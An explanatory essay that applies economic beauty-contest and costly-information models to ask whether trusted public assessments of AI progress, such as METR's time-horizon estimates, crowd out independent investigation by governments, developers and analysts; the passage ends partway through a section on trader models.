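# Do trusted public assessments of AI progress discourage others from investigating?

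## Who measures AI progress, and why others might stop

A public monitor of AI progress is an organization that publishes widely read and trusted assessments of how fast AI is advancing. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anyone can read its assessments for free, so a government office or a research analyst has less reason to investigate privately, that is, to gather evidence at their own expense. Economists call it crowding out when better public information leads parties to gather less evidence of their own, and crowding in when it leads them to gather more. Crowding out can be good, since ten offices don't each need to pay for the same answer. The worry is that the answer is wrong, or that someone with an interest in it has influenced it, and that too few people have the evidence to notice.

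### What the monitors are trying to establish

Monitors want to know whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI itself is the reason. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI systems can do part of any of these tasks. If they then find improvements that make the next systems better at research, each generation speeds up work on the next. Shortages of computing power could weaken this effect, as could the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work. Chan and colleagues expect at least some speed-up but consider the evidence for stronger feedback limited.

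Even the speed of AI progress is hard to judge from outside. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company has sped up.

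Determining what caused the progress is even harder than measuring it. One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed test score. Better algorithms would produce such a fall, but so might better data or larger training runs, and a gain from larger training runs is poor evidence that AI did the research. Asking researchers doesn't settle the question either, because people may misjudge how much time AI tools save them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, with wide uncertainty about both.

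### Who publishes, and who else could look

METR's main public figure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR also reviews developers' own risk reports. Donations pay for most of this work. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, runs some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) itself and collects other results from outside sources. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and a separate $600,000 for computing in July. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also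 helps fund METR. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly reviews evidence gathered by others, so a METR figure repeated in a review of this kind is not independent confirmation of METR's work.

These bodies get very unequal attention. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world can seem to be waiting for the next update to a single METR graph.

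Among others who could investigate, developers are by far the best placed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the company's own tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and survey of model use, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Developers already have much of the information they would need in their records. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible and headcounts as moderately to highly feasible; tracking how many errors human reviewers miss in AI-written code would take more work.

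Governments can ask developers for access or, with the right law, require reports. In 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how much research is automated inside the leading American developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a discussion draft in Congress that would formally authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, with $100 million a year. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals, since developers consider some figures sensitive, such as how they divide their computing power.

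An independent analyst can run a modest test for very little money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees to run one AI agent through eight benchmarks. Costs rise when tests are repeated or tasks are harder. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 to run one model once through one software benchmark. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI cost even more, because they require recruiting and paying skilled engineers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs make benchmarking unaffordable for independent and academic groups, and that private firms have filled the gap while keeping some of their data private.

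Fees pay only for tests of models that outsiders can access. METR's *Featured Research* lists a few assessments made without company involvement, all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Examining a developer's internal work requires an invitation. METR's work at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, drew on training data, results for unreleased models and staff interviews. An analyst could not simply have bought any of these, whether with $800 or $8 million.

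### Some terms from economics

A public signal is an estimate that everyone sees, such as METR's time horizon for a newly released model. A private signal is an estimate that only one party holds, such as Anthropic's benchmark scores for a model it hasn't released.

Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so higher means more accurate. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Time horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to measure the error in doublings, and this interval spans about 3.7. If it is a 95% interval and the errors are roughly bell-shaped on that scale, the standard deviation is about 0.95 doublings, the variance 0.9 and the precision 1.1. Halving the standard deviation would quadruple the precision.

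Strategic complementarity means that each party wants to act more as the others do. Economists write its strength as α; a negative α, called strategic substitutability, means that each party wants to act differently from the others. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. A laboratory that slows down loses much less ground to its rivals if they slow down too. A public estimate is therefore both evidence about AI and a clue to what everyone else who has read it will do.

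A common error is a mistake shared by everyone who relies on the same source. Suppose 25 analysts each make an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.2, because their mistakes largely cancel. If all 25 instead copy one monitor whose error has a standard deviation of 1, their average is off by as much as the monitor is. The time horizon depends on statistical modelling choices, and in METR's *Notes*, Alexander Barry examines how different choices change the estimates. A poor choice would introduce the same error into every forecast built on the chart.

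Capture means that an interested party controls what the monitor reports, openly or through money or access. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how an opportunity for capture can arise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding, and that OpenAI's access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Readers had to take more on trust than they knew at the time, though this doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a score.

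### One analyst and a free estimate

The basic reason to expect crowding out needs only one person. Take an analyst who must put a number on the pace of AI progress, and who loses the square of her error, so that being off by two is four times as bad as being off by one. She starts with no view of her own. A monitor gives her a free estimate with precision q, and she can buy evidence of her own with precision x, at a cost of c per unit. If the two errors are independent and she weights each estimate by its precision, the precisions add up, and her expected squared error is 1/(q + x). So she wants to make this as small as possible:

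total loss = 1/(q + x) + c·x

A little more x shrinks the first term at a rate of 1/(q + x)², which is its marginal value to her. This value falls as the public estimate becomes more accurate. If she already has one unit of her own, the marginal value of more is 1 with no public estimate, but only 1/25, or 0.04, with a public estimate of precision 4.

She keeps buying until that value falls to the price, which happens when q + x = 1/√c. If c is 0.04, she wants a total precision of 5 and doesn't care where it comes from.

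| Public precision (q) | Own precision she buys (x) | Weight on the public figure | Expected squared error | Cost of her own work | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The error column stays the same until she stops investigating altogether. Before then, the monitor saves her money but doesn't make her more accurate, because each unit of public precision replaces exactly one unit of her own.

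That one-for-one replacement depends on a constant price, which is a reasonable assumption for repeated benchmark runs. If each further unit costs more than the last (say her total cost is 0.004x²), she buys 5 units when there is no monitor, about 3.8 when q is 2, and about 2.3 when q is 5. The monitor then crowds out only some of her purchases, however large q is.

Start-up costs have the opposite effect. Suppose the price is constant again, but she must also spend 0.05 on building tests or negotiating access before she learns anything. Once q passes roughly 3.05, her investigation no longer repays its start-up cost, and she drops from about 2 units of her own to none. Her expected squared error jumps from 0.20 to about 0.33. A slightly better public estimate has made her less accurate, although she is no worse off once the money she saves is counted. Serious investigations of AI developers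 probably resemble this case more than the one without start-up costs, because so much of the effort goes into gaining access.

These calculations describe a hypothetical person and assume she knows how good the monitor is. If she thinks q is 4 but the monitor is biased, 80% of the bias carries over into her answer.

### Crowding out and its look-alikes

An analyst can rely more on a public figure without it crowding out her own research. Suppose the analyst has already gathered 3 units of her own evidence and the public precision rises from 2 to 6. The weight she puts on the public figure should rise from 40% to 67%, but she still has all her own evidence and can check it if the monitor's number looks odd. Heavy press attention to METR's graph is evidence that people rely on it, but on its own it isn't evidence that anyone has cancelled an investigation.

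An outsider may also not investigate because she can't, which is different from deciding that checking is a waste of money. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going. Anthropic also removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In terms of the example, c is infinite for an outsider who can't check the finding because she lacks this information.

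High prices have the same effect, but less completely. If c rises from 0.04 to 0.25, the analyst buys 2 units instead of 5, even with no monitor. So a fall in independent benchmarking while testing costs were rising wouldn't by itself show that METR or Epoch AI had displaced anyone.

A party is crowded out only if it could gather evidence itself and gathers less because the published figure is good. The test is whether it would gather more if that figure were no longer available and access and prices stayed the same. Developers would probably change least, since they need internal measurements to build their products, and McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace after METR's. Governments and independent analysts seem more likely to be crowded out, because they would be paying for something close to what METR provides for free. That is an inference from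 their incentives, and nobody appears to have measured it.

If others stop investigating, public assessments of AI progress could go without an independent check. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it faulted the staff survey for its sample size and framing. METR could do this because it had its own evidence and experience to compare with Anthropic's. Someone would need the same to catch a comparable weakness in METR's work. It is an open question whether trust in the monitors is reducing the number of people who could do so, and how much that would matter if a monitor turned out to be wrong or captured.

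## The Colombo–Femminis–Pavan model, worked with numbers

The analyst in the last example cared only about being right. Developers and governments deciding how to respond to fast AI progress also care what the others do, which changes how valuable a public assessment is to them. The standard model of this problem comes from monetary economics, where the monitor is a central bank and its readers are firms and traders.

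Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) started this line of research by showing that a more accurate public announcement can leave a group worse off. In their model, the parties get a fixed amount of private evidence for free, so the announcement has no research to crowd out. Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis then made the parties pay for accuracy, and in 2014 they and Alessandro Pavan extended the model to many more kinds of economy. None of this work concerns AI monitors. Applying it to AI, as this section does, is an inference, and the worked numbers are new calculations from the published formulas.

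### Being right and being in step

Call the true rate of acceleration in AI progress θ. Each party chooses an action a, which is how far it slows down (if it is a developer) or prepares (if it is a government or an analyst). Measure actions on the same scale as θ, so that a party who knew the truth and ignored everyone else would choose a = θ. The average action is A. Each party wants to make this as small as possible:

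loss = (1 − α)(a − θ)² + α(a − A)²

The first term penalizes misjudging AI, and the second penalizes acting differently from others. At α = 0.5 the two terms have equal weight. *Knowing What Others Know*, by Hellwig and Veldkamp, uses the same loss function. Economists call this kind of game a beauty contest, after Keynes's newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick.

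Everyone sees a public signal y with precision τy. Each party also holds a private signal x with precision τx. The errors are independent and bell-shaped, and nobody knows anything else. (In the published models the parties also share some background knowledge, whose precision simply adds to τy.)

A party's best action is (1 − α) times its estimate of θ plus α times its estimate of A. Suppose the others put a weight of w on their private signals and 1 − w on the public one. With many parties the private errors cancel, so A = wθ + (1 − w)y. A party that works this out will put a weight of (1 − α + αw) × τx/(τx + τy) on its own private signal. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal w, which gives:

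w = (1 − α)τx / [(1 − α)τx + τy]

If the party cared only about accuracy, the weight would be τx/(τx + τy). Because it also wants to match others, it treats its own evidence as if the precision were multiplied by 1 − α. The public signal is a better guide to what the others will do, so the party gives it more weight than is justified by its value as evidence about AI.

This causes the harm Morris and Shin describe. With α = 0.8 and private precision fixed at 10, the mean squared error is 0.10 when there is no monitor. Adding a weak monitor with a precision of 1.2 raises the error to about 0.156, because the monitor's estimate gets a weight of 37.5% when it should get about 11%. The monitor needs a precision of 6 to bring the error back down to 0.10.

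Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, states that a small improvement in public information does harm only if α is above 0.5 and τy is below (2α − 1)(1 − α)τx. That bound is never more than an eighth of τx, so the public estimate has to be less than an eighth as precise as what each party already holds. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued on similar grounds that Morris and Shin's result favours transparency except in very special circumstances. For example, if public and private precision are equal, the group always does better than with no public information.

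A developer with full internal records might know eight times as much about its own AI progress as it could learn from METR's chart, but an outside analyst almost certainly doesn't. So if private evidence were fixed, there would be little reason to worry about outsiders giving METR too much weight.

### Do AI developers want to match each other?

The sign of α matters a lot for what follows, and for AI developers it isn't obvious.

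There is a decent case that it's positive, because a laboratory that slows down loses less ground if its rivals do the same. The risk itself could have the same effect. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, a laboratory's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) describe a similar case, in which investors decide how much to put into a new sector whose profitability depends partly on how much everyone else invests. Because the investors all want to move together, investment is very sensitive to public news.

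But if the first developer to reach some capability takes most of the market, a rival's pause is a chance to get ahead, and α is negative. Ordinary competition also tends to make α negative. In a Cournot game, the textbook model of firms choosing how much to produce, each firm wants to produce more when its rivals produce less. A developer might also reason that other developers' caution makes the world safe enough without its own.

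Several companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but we can't infer from this that they would match one. A company has reason to endorse a slowdown whether it would slow down too or hopes to race while others hold back.

A positive α seems more likely for outsiders. An analyst who is wrong along with everyone else usually suffers less than one who is wrong alone. A government that regulates much more strictly than its neighbours may lose companies to them, although it might also be tempted to let other governments do the expensive preparation.

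Real parties won't all share one α, either. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) studies beauty contests in which each party wants to match particular others. Public information then lowers welfare only if the parties' centralities differ in specific ways. Centrality measures how connected a party is, counting indirect links as well as direct ones. Some parties are worse off when their neighbours learn what others know. Murayama also finds that parties may share too little information with each other even when sharing is free.

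### When private evidence costs money

Now let each party buy private precision at a cost of c per unit, after seeing how precise the monitor is. The benefit of buying more comes from reducing the noise that a party's private error adds to its action. That noise has a variance of w²/τx. It appears in both terms of the loss, with weights of 1 − α and α, so it counts in full. An extra unit of precision reduces it by w²/τx². (The party will also adjust w slightly, but w is already at its best value, so a small adjustment makes no difference to the loss.)

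The party keeps buying until this benefit equals the price, which happens when w/τx = √c. Substituting the formula for w gives:

(1 − α) / [(1 − α)τx + τy] = √c

τx = 1/√c − τy/(1 − α)

This holds until private precision reaches zero, at τy = (1 − α)/√c. Above that value, nobody investigates. *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (Colombo and Femminis, 2007) derives the same formula.

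So each unit of public precision reduces private precision by 1/(1 − α) units. At α = 0.5 that's two units, compared with one for the lone analyst, who had nobody to match.

The extra loss comes from the parties reacting to each other. When the others investigate less, their actions follow the public signal more closely. A party that wants to match them has more reason to follow the public signal and less reason to gather evidence that might lead it to act differently. Colombo and Femminis describe the decisions to invest in private information as strategic complements, meaning that the more the others investigate, the more each party wants to.

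Here are the numbers for α = 0.5 and c = 0.01, which make τx equal to 10 − 2τy:

| Public precision (τy) | Private precision (τx) | Total precision | Weight on private signal | Mean squared error | Part of the error everyone shares | Research cost | Group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 60% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
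| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The mean squared error is w²/τx + (1 − w)²/τy. In the second row, for instance, it's 0.36/6 + 0.16/2 = 0.14.

The monitor makes everyone's estimates worse than they would be without it until its precision reaches 10. The mean squared error doubles as public precision goes from 0 to 5. Almost none of this loss of accuracy is the harm that Morris and Shin described. If private precision had stayed at 10, a monitor with a precision of 5 would have reduced the error to 0.075.

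The shared part of the error may matter more for AI than the total, because the outcome may depend on how much the industry slows down as a whole. In the first row, each party is somewhat wrong, but their mistakes cancel, so the average action is exactly right. In the fourth row, everyone makes the monitor's mistake, so the average action has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.45. This assumes an honest monitor whose errors average out to zero over time; a biased one would push everyone in the same direction every time.

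The model's results would be a bit weaker for real developers. The model has a huge number of tiny parties, but frontier AI has a handful of large companies. Their private errors wouldn't cancel completely even without a monitor, and each company is big enough to change the average on its own.

### Why the group still comes out ahead

Group loss, in the last column of the table, falls even though the estimates get worse. It equals (1 − α) times the mean squared error, plus research costs. It leaves out the penalty for differing from others because, in Morris and Shin's version of the game, a party is penalized only for being further from the others than parties are on average, so the gains and losses from this penalty sum to zero across the group.

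The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose being out of step harms the group, as it would if clashing national rules wasted everyone's money. Group loss in the first four rows is then 0.20, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10. It falls even faster than before because following the same public estimate keeps everyone in step.

The gain comes mostly from lower research costs. Introducing a monitor with a precision of 5 raises the loss from errors by 0.05 but saves 0.10 in research. If research has a constant cost of c per unit of precision, each unit of public precision reduces group loss by exactly c while the parties are still investigating, whatever the value of α.

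Colombo and Femminis conclude that public information improves welfare whenever a unit of its precision costs no more than a unit of private precision. In their model the parties fund the monitor through a tax, so the relevant cost is the cost per head. If 50 parties share the cost equally, a unit of public precision could cost up to 50 times as much as a private unit and still be worth buying. This is a strong argument for funding bodies like METR.

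That doesn't mean the resulting estimates will be good, though. Suppose public and private precision both cost 0.01 per head. A planner following Colombo and Femminis's rule would choose a public precision of about 7.1, and nobody would investigate privately. The mean squared error would be about 0.14, which is worse than the 0.10 the parties achieve on their own. The planner would still prefer this outcome because the total cost is lower.

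*The Welfare Implications of Costly Information Provision* (Colombo and Femminis, 2011) again strongly favours transparency wherever parties want to match each other. It reaches the opposite conclusion for activities like pollution, where each party harms the rest and α is negative. In those cases the parties already act too much alike, and a more precise public signal makes this worse. An AI race in which every developer adds to a common risk looks at least a little like pollution, so the paper's case for public information may not extend to it.

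### How much depends on α

The table below fixes c at 0.01 and public precision at 4, and varies only α. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives a general version of the formula that also covers negative α.

| α | Private precision removed per unit of public precision | Private precision left | Total precision | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 0.091 |
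| 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

At α = 0, total precision stays at 10, as it did for the lone analyst, and the monitor saves money without changing anyone's accuracy. When α is 0.8, the parties stop investigating once public precision reaches 2. If the parties want to differ from each other, the monitor still crowds out some research but leaves them better informed overall.

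So there is least reason to worry about crowding out among AI developers if they are in a race, and most reason to worry among parties who badly want to agree, such as governments trying to coordinate policy or analysts who fear standing out.

### Using evidence well and gathering enough of it

A group can fail by putting the wrong weights on its evidence or by gathering the wrong amount of it. The 2014 paper separates these two failures, and the example above contains both. *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Szkup, 2012) sets out the main results from a draft.

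In the row with a public precision of 4, each party has 2 units of its own evidence. The most accurate weight on that evidence would be a third, but the parties give it only 20%. This underweighting raises the mean squared error from about 0.167 to 0.18, a small part of the total rise from 0.10 to 0.18. Most of the rise comes from research that the parties no longer do.

Whether they do too little research depends on whose losses count. Suppose only the group's losses count, and the loss from being out of step cancels out as before. A planner who controlled both the weights and the purchases would want a total precision of √((1 − α)/c), or about 7.1. With no monitor, the parties buy 10, which is too much, because each buys partly to stay close to the others and that doesn't benefit the group. With a public precision of 4, they end up with a total of 6, which is slightly too little. The total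 falls below the planner's level once public precision exceeds about 2.9.

If a developer underestimates the acceleration and slows down too little, much of the harm could fall on people outside the group, who had no say in how much it investigated. Let k be the harm to outsiders per unit of squared error. The parties ignore k, so they behave as in the main table, but the planner now wants a total precision of √((1 − α + k)/c). If k is 5, the planner wants about 23, and the parties gather less than half of that even without a monitor.

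Each unit of public precision between 0 and 5 lowers the group's loss by 0.01 and raises the mean squared error by 0.02. So when k is above 0.5, a more precise monitor makes society worse off over that range. At k = 5, total loss including outsiders rises from 0.65 with no monitor to 1.10 at a public precision of 5, and precision has to exceed roughly 8.5 before the monitor is better than having none. The general break-even value of k is (1 − α)²/α, which is 3.2 when α is 0.2 and 0.05 when α is 0.8.

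Nobody seems to have estimated k for AI. It's unlikely to be below 0.5 for a leading developer, because so many of the people hurt by a badly timed release would own no shares in the company. If k is at least 0.5, the reassuring column in the main table is the wrong one to use, and the monitor's precision matters much more than the research it saves.

Parties can also gather too little information even when they use what they have perfectly. At α = 0 they weigh all their evidence correctly and stop at a total precision of 10, where gathering more is no longer worthwhile for them. With k = 5, the social optimum is about 24. This fits a proposition Szkup reports, that parties who use information efficiently still gather too little of it if scattered actions directly harm others. More private precision would reduce the scatter, but the party that gathers it gets only part of the benefit.

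The monitor doesn't cause the problem in that last case, since total precision is 10 with or without it. Szkup also reports that better public information always increases welfare when parties gather too little information and their wish to match others doesn't go too far beyond what is socially useful. So when there is too little private research, a monitor is harmful only if the parties also care too much about matching others.

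One remedy would be to pay parties to investigate more. Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2025), in *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information*, show that a well-designed subsidy can get firms to collect information and use it in society's interest, even though nobody can verify what they collected. They give investment in AI as an example. Their subsidy is for firms whose investment benefits others, so a subsidy for governments and analysts who investigate AI progress would need its own design.

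### When the price isn't constant

Everything so far assumes that each unit of private precision costs the same. Ui found that parties give up less of their own research when each additional unit of precision costs more than the last.

To see by how much, let total research cost be 0.0005τx², which again makes the parties buy 10 units when there is no monitor. With α = 0.5 and a public precision of 5, they now keep about 4.7 units instead of none, because they give up their most expensive research first and the rest is cheap enough to keep. The mean squared error is about 0.115, compared with 0.20 before. As public precision rises, the error peaks at around 0.12 and then falls.

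Rising costs seem realistic for outsiders studying AI. An analyst can run the first few benchmarks for hundreds of dollars, but the next useful piece of evidence may need a team of engineers or an agreement with a developer. With costs like these, outsiders would still do some cheap checking however good METR's assessments became. But the start-up costs in the lone analyst's case discourage checking, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of evidence.

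When each extra unit of precision costs the same, public information always improves group welfare, because parties save so much on research. When each extra unit costs more than the last, public information crowds out less research, as Ui shows. This is good for accuracy, but parties save less, so the harm Morris and Shin described can return. For example, if total cost rises with the square of precision, better public information can reduce group welfare once α is above 0.75.

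A government deciding how much to publish usually won't know anyone's research costs. Ui's *Optimal and Robust Disclosure* considers a policymaker who prepares for the worst possible cost function. In a beauty contest, this policymaker should publish everything, because worst-case welfare always rises with more public information. Welfare here again counts only the parties' own errors and costs.

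*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui 2022) models research costs differently. Parties can choose any kind of private signal, and its cost depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so going from a precision of 1 to 2 costs as much as going from 5 to 10. More public information then reduces a party's total information if and only if α is positive. At α = 0, public and private evidence are perfect substitutes, so the total doesn't change. When α is positive, a unit of public evidence is worth more than a unit of private evidence because it also helps a party match the others, so the party gives up more than one unit of private evidence for each unit of public evidence it receives.

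The constant-price model gives the same answer. Its total precision is 1/√c − τyα/(1 − α), which falls as τy rises only when α is positive. So under both descriptions of research costs, people become less informed because they wish to match others. This does not hold with rising costs, where total precision at α = 0 is higher with a monitor than without one, and may still be higher if α is slightly positive.

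In all of these versions, private research falls as public information improves, though by different amounts. In models with other assumptions, it can rise.

### Who is left investigating

The parties so far have all faced the same price for information. *Information acquisition, dissemination, and transparency of monetary policy* (Wong, 2008) lets the price vary across firms. Each firm can pay to learn the true state of the economy exactly, and only firms with low enough costs do so. When the central bank's announcement improves, fewer firms pay.

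In a simple version of the model, there are ten parties and α is zero. Learning the truth costs the first party 0.01, the second 0.03, and so on up to 0.19 for the tenth. A party that relies on the monitor has an expected squared error of 1/τy, where τy is the public precision, so it investigates only if learning the truth costs less than 1/τy. When τy is 5, all ten investigate. When it is 10, only the five with the lowest costs do, and when it is 25, only two do.

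At a precision of 5, everyone knows the truth, so they all act alike. At 10, half know it and the other half copy the monitor, so the more precise announcement makes their actions differ. Colombo and Femminis (2011) point to this as a way public information could reduce welfare in Wong's model.

In AI, developers have the lowest costs of investigating because they already have the relevant records. If Wong's model applies, they would be the last ones still investigating, even though their own progress is in question. Governments and independent analysts, whose checking we would most want, would drop out first. The number of investigators could therefore be a poor guide to how much independent checking is left.

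Wong also lets the central bank learn from the firms. The bank can't see the state of the economy directly, so it infers that state from what firms do and announces the result. When the announcements are good, firms rely on them instead of on their own research. Their behaviour then mostly reflects what the bank has already said, so the bank learns less from watching them.

How far this applies to an AI monitor depends on where it gets its evidence. METR runs its own tests, so it could still estimate the time horizon if every outside analyst stopped work. A review like the International AI Safety Report would be affected more, since it would have fewer independent findings to draw on.

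## Models in which public assessments increase private research

Economists have found several ways to reverse the crowding out in the earlier models, mostly by changing the decision the parties face or the kind of information they can acquire. As before, the applications to AI are inferences, and most of the numbers are new calculations.

### Wanting to know what others know

When α is positive, each party wants to do what the others do. If the others investigate, it has more reason to investigate too, because learning the truth then also tells it what they will do. Hellwig and Veldkamp describe this as wanting to know what others know. When α is negative, parties look for information that others lack.

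This effect is too weak to produce more than one equilibrium if each party buys its own independent evidence, but it can produce many if they buy copies of the same thing, such as an industry report. Suppose α is still 0.5, the price is still 0.01 per unit of precision, and everyone has read the same material, with a total precision of τ. A little more precision is worth 1/τ² per unit to a party if it comes from material the others have also read. If nobody else has read the material, it is worth (1 − α)²/τ², only a quarter as much, because it doesn't help the party predict the others. So each party will match what the others read until the total reaches 10, but none will read more than the others once it reaches 5. Any total from 5 to 10 is therefore an equilibrium.

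If a monitor then publishes a free estimate with a precision of 2, the total can still be anything from 5 to 10, so parties buy between 3 and 8 units instead of between 5 and 10. A group that had settled on 5 might move up to 8 if publicity around the monitor makes each party think the others are reading more about AI. A group that had settled on 10 might equally drop to 3. The model therefore allows crowding in but doesn't predict it. And because everyone buys the same material, the extra research does little to protect them from a common error.

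Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, find a similar ambiguity when investigation is all or nothing, which is closer to negotiating access to a developer's records. Suppose a party can learn the exact truth for 0.1. If public precision is τy, learning the truth is worth 1/τy when everyone else investigates, but only (1 − α)²/τy when nobody else does. At α = 0.5, everyone investigates when public precision is below 2.5, and nobody does when it is above 10. Between those values, either outcome can persist. A better public estimate never makes investigating more attractive in this model, but in that range a monitor could still move a group from nobody investigating to everyone investigating by convincing each party that the others were doing so.

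Ui describes an equilibrium in which better public information increases private research. It arises when the cost of research depends on how much uncertainty the research removes, α is above 0.5, and public precision is within a middle band. If α is 0.8 and each halving of the remaining variance costs about 0.014, the band runs from 2 to about 3.1. At a public precision of 2.5, there are three equilibria, in which each party holds about 24, 1.3 or 0 units of private precision. At a public precision of 3, the figures are 15, 5 and 0, so private precision nearly quadruples in the middle equilibrium.

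A real group seems unlikely to do this. If the others hold 1.3 units and public precision rises to 3, a party's best response is to cut its holding to about 0.5. Once everyone has done that, each party's best response is to hold zero. The parties would reach 5 units only if each expected all the others to move there first. So although this is an equilibrium, it's a poor reason to expect an AI monitor to stimulate research.

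### When a slowdown needs enough participants

In the models so far, parties choose how much to act, but in a game of regime change they choose only whether to act, and the outcome changes once enough of them do. In *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, Szkup and Trevino let the parties buy information before they choose. Their example is foreign investment in an emerging economy, but a joint slowdown in AI development could have the same structure.

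Let s measure how favourable conditions are. The slowdown works if the share of developers who join is at least 1 − s, so half must join when s is 0.5 and a fifth when it is 0.8. A developer gains 0.5 by joining a slowdown that works, loses 0.5 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. Each developer sees a public estimate of s, buys private evidence, and then decides whether to join.

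A developer wants information only to avoid joining a slowdown that fails or staying out of one that works. Suppose the public estimate is 0.5, the tipping point in this example, and each developer has a private precision of 16. If public precision rises from 1 to 4, the chance of a mistake rises from about 8% to 15%, because a more precise estimate of 0.5 means the true value is probably closer to the tipping point, where even a small private error can lead to the wrong choice. With a vaguer estimate, the true value is more often far to one side, and the developer can easily tell which side from its own evidence.

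The table gives the value of a little more private precision, in thousandths per unit, while everyone's private precision stays at 16.

| Public estimate of s | Value when public precision is 1 | Value when public precision is 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.99 | up 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.10 | almost none |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.43 | down 57% |

When the public estimate is far from the tipping point, a more precise estimate makes everyone more certain of the outcome. If conditions look good, the added precision also leads more developers to join, so the slowdown can work even in somewhat worse conditions. The outcome is then less often in doubt, so private research is less valuable. Szkup and Trevino prove this pattern for the case where both mistakes are equally harmful. Their simulations suggest that when the harms differ, there is still some range of public estimates where more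 precision increases private research.

The model assumes payoffs that favor a slowdown. A player who stays out earns nothing even when the slowdown works, whereas a real developer might race ahead while its rivals paused. METR measures AI progress, not the prospects of a slowdown, so its figures matter in this model only if they affect how many participants a slowdown would need.

The first row of the table doesn't depend on any of that, though, because the other developers' behaviour doesn't affect the calculation when the estimate is exactly 0.5. A single government with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow the release of an AI system, would value extra research more for the same reason, provided a wrong decision were equally harmful however close the system was to the threshold. The model's most useful lesson for AI seems to be that a precise report that a system is close to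 a danger threshold gives readers a reason to investigate further.

### Traders who move the price

Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* studies a trader who buys private information about an asset and then trades on it. Market makers set the price after seeing the total of her orders and those of someone trading at random. If she buys a lot of the asset, they suspect that she knows something and raise the price she pays.

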